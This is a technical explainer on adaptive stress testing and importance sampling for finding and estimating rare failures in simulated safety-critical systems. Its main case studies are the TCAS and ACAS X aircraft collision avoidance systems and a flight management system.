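The compiled ACAS X program did not expose its internal state, so a learner could not use that state to choose actions. Lee and colleagues instead have the search control the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each step, the search supplies a seed, which the simulator uses to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator then moves forward one step and returns the likelihood of that disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

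A list of seeds therefore fixes the run up to that point. To return to an earlier situation, the search resets the simulator and feeds it the same seeds. This works even if the search cannot read the state of some parts of the simulator, as long as every random draw depends on the seed. If one component had its own source of randomness, the replay would reach a different situation.

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It grows a tree in which each node stands for a list of seeds. For each node, it records N, the number of visits. For each seed it has tried at that node, it records n, the number of times it followed that seed, and Q, the average total reward afterwards.

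1. Start at the root, which is the beginning of the run.
2. If the node has fewer than kN^α seeds, add a new random seed and follow it.
3. Otherwise, follow the existing seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list of seeds is one that the tree does not yet contain. Add it to the tree.
5. Finish the run with random seeds. This part is the rollout.
6. Add up the rewards and update the average Q for each seed that the run followed inside the tree.
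7. If the whole run has the highest total so far, save its seeds.
8. Start again at the root until the budget runs out, then return the saved seeds.

Step 2 is called progressive widening. There are so many possible seeds that a search that could try a new one on every visit would gather little information about any of them. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85 in their aircraft tests, so a node with 100 visits may have about 25 seeds (0.5 × 100^0.85 ≈ 25), and the root of a tree with 2,000 visits may have about 320. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026), which uses the same kind of tree search to plan reliability tests, sets k to 3 and α to 0.5, which allows 30 seeds after 100 visits but only about 134 after 2,000.

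The formula in step 3 balances seeds that have done well against seeds that have rarely been tried. Suppose that a node has 20 visits and two seeds. The first has an average of −200 over 16 tries, and the second has −240 over four. With c = 100, the value that Lee and colleagues use, the formula's second term is 43 for the first seed and 87 for the second, so their scores are −157 and −153. The search follows the second seed although its average is worse. With c = 1, it would follow the first. A sensible c depends on the units of the reward, including the size of the bonus.

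Step 7 saves the best run because that run often comes from a rollout, and the tree does not store rollouts. The 2015 version had no such step. It searched for a while, chose the seed with the best average as the first in the sequence, and then searched again for the next seed.

Each pass through the loop simulates a whole run, so 2,000 passes of at most 50 steps require up to about 100,000 simulator steps, plus the time to maintain the tree.

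Using seeds also limits what the search can find easily. Neighboring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot take a gust that nearly caused a failure and make it slightly stronger. It can only choose among gusts that the disturbance model produces. Choosing this way works well when a failure needs several moderately unusual disturbances in a row. If each of ten steps needs a disturbance from the worst tenth of the range, a random run will produce all ten once in ten billion tries. But a node with 25 seeds has a 93% chance of including a suitable disturbance, and the search can look for the next one from there, provided that the miss distance leads it to the right seed.

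When a failure depends on one extremely rare disturbance, the tree has no such advantage. The toy problem is an extreme case because it has only one step. With 10,000 passes and the settings above, the search would try only about 1,250 different values of x and repeat them in the remaining passes. Its chance of hitting the narrow strip would be about 5%, compared with 35% for 10,000 ordinary random draws.

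### Using a neural network instead

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the tree with deep reinforcement learning. They test a car approaching a crosswalk, where the disturbances are the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrians. A neural network takes the state of the simulation (each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car) as input and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbance. After each batch of simulated runs, training adjusts the network's weights to make disturbances that led to high rewards more probable.

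The network generates disturbances from its own distribution, and the disturbance model still gives their likelihood. The network can therefore produce values that the disturbance model would almost never generate, and it can adjust them gradually, which a search over seeds cannot do. It also applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, whereas a tree search has to start again in each branch.

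The network can also control each of several pedestrians separately, which the tree search cannot do because one seed determines all their movements at once. Keeping one pedestrian's movement therefore means keeping the others' as well.

Koren and colleagues report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search, but their figures support this in only two of the three scenarios. The tree search needed 491 million, 1.85 million and 1.61 billion steps, and the network needed 800,000, 800,000 and one million, which is 43% of the tree search's total in the second scenario. The tree search totals are also the average for one search multiplied by 100, on the grounds that a tester would need that many searches to trust the result. A single tree search took an average of 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to reach its first collision. Compared with a single search,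 the network needed about one-sixth as many steps in the first scenario and one-sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the second. The network did find runs with a better reward in all three.

In that comparison, however, Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + M) as the reward at each step instead of the log-likelihood. M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its mean in units of its usual variation. For a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is −M²/2 plus a constant, so the two formulas can rank failures differently. For example, one ten-step run might have a single disturbance with M = 4 and the rest at zero, while another has M = 1 at every step. The true log-likelihoods, without the constant, are −8 and −5, so the second run has about 20 times the density. The substitute gives −1.6 and −6.9, which ranks one violent disturbance above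 many mild ones, roughly the reverse of what AST is for.

A network that reads the simulation state also cannot test a simulator that hides it. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) partly overcomes this limit with a recurrent network, which keeps information from earlier observations in memory. The network learns to steer several ships toward a ship with a collision avoidance system, in a simulator built from components that expose only their inputs and outputs. Its memory lets it infer some of the hidden state but, unlike replaying seeds, does not return the simulator to exactly the same state.

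### What "most likely" means

For the toy problem, a perfect AST search would return x = 3, although the region below −3.2 has about 16 times as much probability as the narrow strip. An engineer who fixed every failure in the strip would leave nearly all of the failure probability in place.

This happens because AST uses only the density, which has to be multiplied by the size of a region to give a probability. The answer can even depend on how the tester describes the disturbance. Suppose the tester records each gust as a percentile instead of a speed, so that an average gust is 0.5 and a gust stronger than 99.9% of others is 0.999. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has a density of 1, and all the failures in the toy problem become equally likely, even though the system, the weather and the failure probability haven't changed.

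Ordinary changes of unit don't affect the ranking of runs as long as all the runs have the same length. For example, a density per knot becomes about 1.94 times as large when stated per meter per second. If each run includes 50 wind speeds, this multiplies the density of every run by about 270 trillion.

When runs differ in length, the choice of units can change which failure ranks as more likely. Suppose one failure takes two gusts, each with a density of 0.25 per knot, and another takes three gusts, each with a density of 0.35 per knot. The products are 0.063 and 0.043, so the shorter failure seems more likely. In meters per second, the products are 0.24 and 0.31, so the longer failure seems more likely. AST simulations vary in length because they stop as soon as a failure occurs, so the choice of units acts as a hidden reward for short or long runs.

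Lee and colleagues call the density of an encounter an "unnormalized measure of likelihood of occurrence", and describe one TCAS failure with a density of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ as more likely than another with 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The first ends after 40 seconds and the second after 50. Their model has up to three commands per aircraft each second, so ten more seconds can add 60 values. With 60 more values, a change of units that doubled the density of each value would raise the longer encounter's density relative to the shorter one's by a factor of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, far more than the ratio of 68,000 between the two. The encounters also begin from different positions, and the densities don't account for how often aircraft get into either position. The first failure may well be more common in service, but we can't conclude that from these densities.

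In a long run, the most likely sequence of disturbances is not a typical one. Consider 50 steps with six independent disturbances each, all from the standard normal distribution. The sequence with the highest density has all 300 values at exactly zero, and no real run looks like that. In a typical run the squares of the values add up to about 300, which makes its density lower by a factor of e¹⁵⁰. A search for the highest density therefore removes all the noise that the failure does not need and returns an unnaturally quiet run with a few disturbances that cause the failure. This can make the failure easier to understand, but it does not show how the failure would usually come about. In the crosswalk tests, this effect explains part of the tree search's lower score, because the seeds kept producing ordinary sensor noise while the network learned to set it almost to zero.

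Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures", since every other failure is at most as likely. This is correct for the density of each individual run if the search has found the maximum, but it doesn't usefully bound the overall probability of failure. For example, if a system with the 300 disturbances above fails whenever their squares add up to more than 250, its most likely failure has a density e¹²⁵ times lower than that of the quietest run, yet the system fails about 98% of the time.

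### Convergence, and searches that stop

Monte Carlo tree search with progressive widening converges to the best choice as the number of passes grows without limit. This result, which Lee and colleagues cite, is a reason to think that the method does not systematically miss failures that the simulator can produce. The result gives no guarantee for a search that stops after 2,000 passes.

The search can take extremely long to find the best result. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem that misleads the selection rule in step 3, and Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected and extended the proof. The problem is a chain of decisions to stop or continue. With 25 decisions, stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.96, stopping at the second gives 0.92, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing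 all 25 times gives 1. The reward for stopping falls with each step toward the best result, so the search keeps going back to the early exits. Orseau and Munos prove that, with one version of the rule, the search needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ runs to reach the end for the first time. Trying every path in a tree of that depth would take 2²⁵ runs, or about 34 million. With the logarithmic version that AST uses, the number of runs needed grows even faster with depth.

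These bounds do not transfer directly to AST. Orseau and Munos note that in a deterministic problem like this one, an algorithm could avoid the trap by never visiting the same ending twice. AST also finishes its runs at random and saves the best one, so it can find a result that its averages would not have led it to. But real encounters can have the feature that causes the trouble. If two aircraft must first turn away from each other before a second turn brings them together, the early steps of that failure look safe. Many runs that pass through those steps end with a large miss distance, and Q averages over all of them, although AST needs only one good run.

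When the search stops, it returns the run with the highest total reward that it has simulated. If that run is a failure, it is a real counterexample, and anyone can check it by replaying the seeds. It may not be the most likely failure, because there may be a likelier one in a part of the tree that the search never reached. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that AST tends to converge on a local optimum. The reward encourages this to some extent, because once the search has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a likelier one and gets no extra reward for finding a different kind. Lee and colleagues say that if the returned run is safe, it remains uncertain whether the search missed a failure or no failure is possible from the starting position.

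### Failures that another system avoids

A developer replacing an old system may care less about the new system's most likely failure than about failures the old one would have prevented. An ordinary AST search is a poor way to look for these, because many of the failures it finds will come from encounters that no system could resolve. Replaying each failure on the old system only filters the results after the search.

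Differential adaptive stress testing (DAST), which Lee and colleagues developed for this purpose, runs two simulators side by side. They are identical except that one contains the system under test and the other the baseline. At every step the search sends the same seed to both. The total reward is made up of

- the bonus R_E if the system under test fails, or −d₁ if it ends safely at a miss distance of d₁;
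- −R_E if the baseline fails, or +d₂ if it ends safely at a miss distance of d₂;
- the log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulators.

If both systems fail, the bonuses cancel. The two simulators together behave like one larger simulator that takes a seed and returns a reward, so the tree search runs on them unchanged. Lee and colleagues used this method to search for encounters that ACAS X handles worse than TCAS, and for encounters that TCAS handles worse.

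The bonus has to be larger here than in ordinary AST, because the baseline's miss distance, d₂, adds to the reward without limit. Leaving likelihoods aside, suppose the bonus is 1,000 and distances are in feet. A run in which the system under test fails and the baseline misses by 200 feet scores 1,200. A run in which both are safe, with miss distances of 3,000 and 6,000 feet, scores 3,000. The search would return the second run, even though neither system failed. A developer could cap d₂, since a baseline that already misses by a mile avoids the collision no more surely by missing by five.

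The two systems also face the same encounter only until one issues an instruction that the other does not. Up to that point, the same seeds produce the same disturbances. Afterwards the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can make the pilots in the two simulators fly differently. This is realistic, because pilots react to their situation, but it means the baseline may have avoided the collision partly because its pilots happened to turn another way. Before blaming the new system, an engineer would want to rerun the baseline from the point where the two diverged, with many different seeds, to see how often it stays safe.

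## What stress testing found in aircraft collision avoidance

TCAS and ACAS X are the last protection against a mid-air collision when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, issue a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. As Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, works out whether a climb or a descent would leave more vertical distance, and picks the weakest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. It allows the pilot five seconds to react. ACAS X accounts for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is and what it will do next, and its designers used an optimization method called dynamic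 programming to balance collision risk against unnecessary alerts. When both aircraft carry a system, the systems exchange messages so that the aircraft do not both climb or both descend.

Collision avoidance leaves little time to spare. A normal climb advisory asks for 1,500 feet per minute, which the pilot should reach by accelerating at a quarter of g. If an aircraft in level flight receives this advisory 20 seconds before the closest point of approach, the pilot takes five seconds to react, and the aircraft will be only about 340 feet higher when it reaches that point.

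RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), TCAS version 7.1 and the Xa/Xo versions of ACAS X are the only collision avoidance systems mandated for operations in Europe. The tests below used prototypes from before 2018.

### The simulated encounters

In each test, all the aircraft carried the same system. For two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues sampled starting positions, speeds and headings that made an NMAC likely, using the encounter model fitted to US radar data. The starting conditions stayed fixed during the search.

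This is the simulator from the opening section. Its sensors were noiseless, and its pilots obeyed every advisory, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. During the delay, they continued to fly as they had intended or, if they were already following an advisory, kept following it. Pilots could turn or change speed at random even while obeying, because an advisory controls only vertical movement.

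No model of three-aircraft encounters had been fitted to radar data, so Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the center, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. They drew speeds, altitudes and climb rates from uniform distributions. These encounters are a hard test for the system, but they don't show how often three aircraft get into such a position.

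### Failures with two aircraft

Adaptive stress testing (AST) found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 18 of 100 starting conditions, using 2,000 simulated runs for each condition. Lee and colleagues also gave AST and direct Monte Carlo equal computing time. AST found more NMACs as the time increased, while direct Monte Carlo found none at any time limit they tried.

In many of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. In one that Lee and colleagues describe in detail, the two aircraft are turning toward each other, and aircraft 1 is slightly higher.

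1. ACAS X advises aircraft 1 to climb and aircraft 2 not to climb.
2. During the five-second delay, the pilot of aircraft 1 continues as before, and the aircraft cross in altitude.
3. Aircraft 1 is now the lower of the two. Its pilot starts the climb, which brings it back toward aircraft 2.
4. ACAS X reverses the advisories, but the pilots follow the old ones for three more seconds.
5. The NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

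If the vertical distance between two aircraft is shrinking at 1,500 feet per minute, it changes by 125 feet in five seconds, more than the 100-foot vertical threshold for an NMAC. A collision avoidance system that allows for the delay can still be wrong about what the pilot will do during it, and the search could choose the pilot's actions. The failure also depended on the turns, which shortened the time available, and on two earlier changes in aircraft 1's vertical speed. Lee and colleagues found that NMACs rarely had a single cause.

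Some of the other failures involved unusual maneuvers. In several, the pilot accelerated hard against the advisory for five seconds and then obeyed it. In others, two aircraft were about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived toward the other. Lee and colleagues consider these maneuvers even less likely in service than the disturbance model implies, because pilots get a traffic alert before the first advisory and the simulator did not model its effect. ACAS X could guard against sudden maneuvers by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more advisories in encounters that would have ended safely without them.

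### Three aircraft and a circular instruction

With three aircraft, AST found an NMAC from 25 of 100 starting conditions, using 1,000 runs for each, compared with 18 of 100 with two aircraft. A third aircraft probably adds risk, but we can't conclude that from this comparison because the starting conditions came from different models and the searches had different budgets. With only 100 starting conditions in each group, chance alone could also produce a gap of seven.

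One group of these failures came from the coordination messages, which determine which aircraft passes above the other for only one pair at a time. Suppose that A is to pass above B, B above C, and A above C. B receives conflicting messages, because it must stay below A and above C. It holds its altitude while A climbs and C descends, and all three are safe. But if C is instead told to pass above A, every aircraft has to pass above one neighbor and below the other. All three then receive conflicting messages and hold their altitude, so no aircraft climbs or descends to avoid the others.

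In Lee and colleagues' example, all three pilots receive a special multi-threat advisory with the same target climb rate. They follow it correctly, but the aircraft converge horizontally without gaining vertical separation, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs after 38 seconds. This failure requires at least three aircraft, so a test with two could not have shown it.

When Lee and colleagues reported this fault, the ACAS X developers already knew about it, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search still found a real fault without guidance on where to look, which is better evidence for the method than a near mid-air collision caused by reckless flying. It is harder to judge how much the fault matters in service, because the starting positions were symmetrical, which may make a circular set of instructions more common than it would be among real aircraft.

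### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

*Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) introduced DAST, the side-by-side search described above. A later study by Lee and colleagues gives the fullest results, comparing a newer ACAS X prototype with TCAS version 7.1. They searched 2,700 starting conditions in each direction, with 3,000 runs per start, and kept the ten highest-reward runs from each start.

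| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Runs kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| NMACs among them | 28 | 39 |
| Starting conditions that led to an NMAC | 10 | 22 |

In one of the 28 encounters, issuing no advisory would have been safer. The two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, when ACAS X issued both pilots an advisory to level off. At that speed, an aircraft covers about 350 feet during the five-second delay and another 300 while leveling off at a quarter of g, so the two crossed in altitude before the advisories could take effect. ACAS X then strengthened the advisory in the original direction, which now brought the aircraft together. From the same starting conditions, TCAS issued no advisory and no NMAC occurred.

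In two other examples, TCAS avoided the NMAC by alerting the pilots earlier. ACAS X waits longer to reduce unnecessary alerts, and it issued 52% fewer than TCAS on a set of 293,101 encounters. Lee and colleagues attribute part of ACAS X's weakness at high vertical speeds to this delay. A designer could therefore remove some of these failures by accepting more alerts.

TCAS had trouble with reversing its advisories. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed in altitude. Following the advisories brought the aircraft closer together, so TCAS reversed them, but the aircraft crossed again while the pilots were reacting. The reversed advisories then made the aircraft cross a third time, leading to an NMAC. From the same starting conditions, ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not reverse them.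 Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain the difference, since both systems must estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitude reports in steps of 25 feet.

### Counting failures and measuring risk

The search found 39% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) when testing TCAS than when testing ACAS X. Direct Monte Carlo studies also favor ACAS X, and Lee and colleagues call this agreement "reassuring". The NMAC counts may add little to those studies.

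The NMACs are not independent, because the ten runs kept from one starting condition may be slight variations of the same failure. Counting starting conditions is therefore safer. If a start that led to an NMAC was equally likely to be on either list, a split at least as uneven as 10 against 22 would occur about 5% of the time. For the NMACs themselves, which split 28 against 39, the figure would be about 22% even if they were all independent. The split in starting conditions is some evidence that the search finds TCAS failures more easily.

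But a system whose failures are easier to find is not necessarily riskier. Suppose one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing from each of ten starting conditions, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance from each of 22. A search that found every such condition would report more than twice as many for the second system, although the first fails about 45 times as often. In a differential search, the size of the bonus for a failure also affects how many NMACs reach the top ten.

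The Monte Carlo studies measure risk directly. Lee and colleagues reproduce these results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which simulated both systems on three sets of encounters. The first row covers the nearly six million encounters from the opening section.

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per 100,000 with TCAS | NMACs per 100,000 with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 20% |
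| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 43.6 | 36.3 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 | 54% |

That set is large enough that sampling error can't explain the advantage of ACAS X, but the size of the advantage depends on the encounters. Lee and colleagues report results from an earlier set of 1.5 million encounters, drawn from the same encounter model as the first row. The NMAC risk with TCAS was 0.8% of the risk without any system, and with ACAS X it was 0.28%. The risk was therefore 65% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, compared with 20% lower in the table. The ACAS X prototype changed between the two sets of simulations, which may also have differed in other ways.

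Differential searches could in principle tell us about the same quantity. Let a be the probability that only ACAS X fails in an encounter, t the probability that only TCAS fails, and b the probability that both fail. Then

P(ACAS X fails) = a + b, and P(TCAS fails) = t + b,

so the difference between the two systems is t − a. In the first row of the table, this difference is 4.35 × 10⁻⁵. Since a can be at most 1.74 × 10⁻⁴, the total for ACAS X, the ratio t/a must be at least 1.25, but it has no upper limit. The observed ratio of 39 to 28 is 1.39, which fits the Monte Carlo result. A ratio of 39 to 1 would have fitted it too. If the search had found far more failures unique to ACAS X, the developers would have had good reason to look for a mistake in the simulator or a weakness that earlier studies had missed. Beyond that, the agreement says little about how much safer ACAS X is.

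The results of the two kinds of study also do not match closely. AST made 200,000 runs in total from 100 starting conditions. At the Monte Carlo rate of 17.4 NMACs per 100,000 encounters, 200,000 random runs should produce about 35 NMACs, yet direct Monte Carlo found none in the comparison with AST. It may have completed far fewer runs. If not, the most likely reason is that a small share of starting conditions accounts for most of the risk, so a sample of 100 can easily contain none of them. Another possible reason is that safety evaluations of ACAS X include sensor noise and altimeter errors, which the AST simulator left out. In either case, the 18 starting conditions from which AST found an NMAC need not resemble the ones that cause most NMACs in a random sample.

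### Failures in a flight management system

A test of navigation software shows even more clearly that the number of failures a search finds can be a poor guide to how often a system fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* examines a component of a commercial system, still under development, that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. Each run used a flight plan from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints. The disturbances were the wind, which followed weather data, and the distance and direction between consecutive waypoints, which followed distributions set by an expert.

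The software reports the length of every turn. A run counted as a failure if any reported length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's radius and angle. The study compared AST with direct Monte Carlo and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a proposal distribution to the worst runs so far. The study also sampled real routes from a navigation database, the developers' usual source of tests. The last column below converts the study's logarithmic miss distance back into a length.

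| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real routes | 0 | none | about 2 inches |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 | about 130 nautical miles |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | about 80 nautical miles |
| AST | 4,394 | 61 | about 160 nautical miles |

AST produced nearly 900 times as many failures as direct Monte Carlo, but the failure probability does not depend on the search method. The Monte Carlo runs gave an estimate of about 0.1%, with a standard error of nearly half that value because there were only five failures. AST's 88% failure rate reflects how the search behaves after it finds a failure. From about the 500th run, it mostly returned to known failures and tried to improve them. Halfway through each run, it also reused its best choice so far, which helped it find failures quickly but tended to produce near copies.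 According to the study, some of the failures differ only slightly.

Many of the failures had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row. Random sampling found its first failure by run 128, so a developer who wanted only one example would have gained little from AST. Only AST found failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. A fix that covered only exact duplicates would have left that fault in place.

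In a typical safe run, the reported and calculated lengths agreed to within a few inches, but in the worst failures they differed by many miles. An error that jumps like this gives hardly any warning as the waypoints get closer to causing a failure. The study also describes its miss distance as a noisy measure. This may explain why the search had little to guide it at first, and AST behaved much like random sampling for the first few hundred runs.

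The study also reports that AST's failures were about 13 times as likely as those from direct Monte Carlo. Its formula divides one log-likelihood by another, which could not give the value of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ reported for the cross-entropy method, so the numbers are presumably ratios of densities. A run has 48 random values, four for each waypoint, so a factor of 13 amounts to about 5% per value. The cross-entropy method did badly partly because it started from waypoints only one nautical mile apart on average, instead of 50, and then settled on one poor region. The study does not vary any method's settings, so a better starting point might change the ranking.

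None of the real routes failed, and their largest disagreement was far below the threshold, so the faults may occur only with flight plans that no airline would file. A mistyped plan could still contain a duplicate waypoint. Whether an aircraft would then fly the wrong path depends on the guidance software and the autopilot, so the study recommends testing each failure in a simulation of the full system.

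## Estimating failure probability by importance sampling

A directed search produces failures far more often than they would occur in service, and importance sampling corrects for the difference. The tester draws disturbances from a proposal distribution q that makes failures common, then weights each failure by the ratio of its disturbances' probability under the disturbance model p to their probability under q. If q generates a certain gust 50 times as often as p does, a failure with that gust counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

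### The weighted estimate

One can write the failure probability P as an integral over disturbances and then multiply and divide by q(x):

P = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx.

The second integral is an average over draws from q. The tester therefore draws x₁, …, x_N from q, simulates each one, and calculates

P̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Direct Monte Carlo is the special case q = p, in which every weight is 1. As long as q can produce every failure that p can, the weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions. Since p appears in every weight, any mistake in the disturbance model carries over to the estimate.

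The precision of the estimate depends on the weights of the failures. Writing E_q and E_p for averages over draws from q and from p,

variance of P̂ = (1/N)(E_q[w(x)² 1{f(x) ∉ ψ}] − P²) = (1/N)(E_p[w(x) 1{f(x) ∉ ψ}] − P²).

The two forms are equal because one factor of w turns an average over q into an average over p. The second form shows that failures add most to the variance when p produces them fairly often and q seldom does, because their weights are then large.

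Even a crude proposal helps in the toy problem, where the system fails if x is between 3 and 3.01 or below −3.2. If the tester draws x uniformly between −5 and 5, a 10% standard error takes about 1,850 runs, compared with 137,000 for direct Monte Carlo. (This proposal cannot produce gusts below −5, but they contribute only 0.04% of P.)

### The ideal proposal

The variance is zero if every draw is a failure and every failure has the same weight. This happens when q is the disturbance model restricted to failures:

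q*(x) = 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) / P.

Every weight is then p(x)/q*(x) = P, so a single run would give P exactly. In the toy problem, 94% of draws from q* would fall below −3.2 and 6% in the narrow strip.

Testers cannot use this proposal directly because its formula contains P, the probability being estimated, so they cannot calculate the weights. Drawing from it also requires knowing which disturbances cause failures. Some random-walk methods can draw from q* approximately without using P, but the weights remain unknown. In practice, testers therefore look for a distribution that resembles q* and has a density they can calculate.

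The ideal proposal is different when the tester controls only some of the randomness, so the same x only sometimes leads to a failure. Cao and Choe note that statisticians derived the ideal proposal for deterministic simulators in the 1950s but only recently for random ones. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show that the best proposal is proportional to √h(x) p(x), where h(x) is the probability that x leads to a failure. Suppose two starting conditions are equally common, but one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.01%. The ideal proposal draws the first only ten times as often as the second, although the first fails 100 times as often. The safer condition still needs a fair number of runs because a failure there has a larger weight.

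### The cross-entropy method

Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe the cross-entropy method as importance sampling with an adaptive proposal distribution. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as the normal distributions, and looks for the member closest to q*, meaning the one that gives draws from q* the highest average log-density. For the normal family, this amounts to fitting a normal distribution to a sample of failures. Early samples may contain no failures, so the method starts by fitting the worst runs available and uses a stricter threshold for "worst" at each iteration.

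1. Start with the disturbance model as the proposal.
2. Draw a batch of disturbances, simulate them, and calculate the robustness of each run.
3. Set a threshold so that the worst 10% of runs, say, fall below it. If that threshold is negative, set it to zero, so that every failure counts.
4. Discard the runs above the threshold and give each of the others its weight p(x)/q(x).
5. Refit the proposal to the weighted runs. For a normal distribution, this means taking their weighted mean and standard deviation.
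6. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.
7. Draw a new batch from the final proposal and calculate the weighted estimate.

The weights in step 5 matter because, after the first round, the proposal already oversamples extreme disturbances. Without weights, each fit would oversample them further, and the proposal would drift toward failures that hardly ever happen.

The table follows the method through the toy problem, with batches large enough that chance plays almost no part.

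| Round | Proposal (mean, standard deviation) | Threshold | Refitted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1.45 | 0.34, 2.06 |
| 2 | 0.34, 2.06 | 0.26 | 0.51, 3.02 |
| 3 | 0.51, 3.02 | 0 | −3.08, 1.55 |

In the first two rounds, the worst runs lie on both sides, so the proposal widens to cover both. In the third round it can fit the failures themselves. A single bell curve has only one peak and fits two separate regions badly, so the proposal moves below −3.2, where most of the failure probability lies. Nearly half of its draws now fail, but only about one in 840,000 lands in the strip. A final batch of 100,000 draws will usually give an estimate of about 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, with an apparent standard error of 0.8%. The estimate is about 6% below the true value of 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, and the batch will probably miss the most likely failure.

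The method also needs a measure such as robustness to rank the safe runs. Uesato and colleagues did not try the method on their own problems, because their simulators output only whether a run failed.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting also works in stages, but it needs no proposal distribution or weights. It divides the path to failure into levels, such as robustness below 50, below 20 and below zero, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. If there are six levels and each of these probabilities is 10%, the probability of failure is one in a million.

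The tester starts with a batch of ordinary runs and keeps those that reach the first level. The program copies these runs, varies the copies at random in a way that respects the disturbance model, and counts how many reach the second level. Six levels of 1,000 runs each make 6,000 runs in total. If the levels behave independently, the relative standard error is about 23%. Direct Monte Carlo would need over 18 million runs to match that. *Subset simulation* is a version of this method that varies the disturbance sequences by a random walk. *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Conflict between Air Traffic Using Subset Simulation* reports that the method can reduce the number of samples by a factor of ten or more.

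The copies are not independent, because many of them descend from the same few runs. If all the runs that survive an early level happen to be heading toward one kind of failure, the later levels may contain no runs heading toward any other kind.

### How an estimate can be precise and wrong

Suppose an AST search on the toy problem has returned x = 3, the most likely failure. A natural next step is to centre the proposal q near that point, for example as a normal distribution with mean 3.005 and standard deviation 0.1. If the tester draws 100,000 values from q, about 3,990 of them land in the strip, each with a weight near 0.0011. The estimated failure probability is 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1.6%, estimated from the variation among the runs.

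The true failure probability is 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 17 times the estimate and about 1,000 standard errors above it, because the proposal missed the whole region below −3.2.

The estimate is still formally unbiased, because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere and q could in principle produce a value below −3.2. It would do so less than once in 10⁸⁰⁰ draws, but the weight would then be large enough to make the average over all possible samples correct. The true variance of the estimate is infinite, since q falls off much faster than p on that side. The tester's standard error of 1.6% is calculated from the sampled weights, none of which come from the region that accounts for nearly all of P. A confidence interval, like the one Schmerling and Pavone (2016) give for their estimates of a robot's collision probability, has the same limitation if the proposal has missed a region.

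Testers often check their weights by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². This equals the number of weights if they are all equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. In this example, the weights of the failures differ by at most about 3%, so their effective sample size is almost exactly 3,990, which looks excellent.

If the tester also included the safe draws, the effective sample size would usually be only a few hundred out of 100,000. But the tester could not detect the missed region from this low number either. The weights depend only on p and q, so the number would be the same for a system that fails only in the strip, for which the estimate of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ is correct.

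### The same error in a simulated pendulum

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* contains an example of this error. One of its four test systems is an inverted pendulum that a controller balances against random torques, and it can fall left or right. The cross-entropy method, which used one proposal for all time steps, learned to push in only one direction, so it produced falls to only one side.

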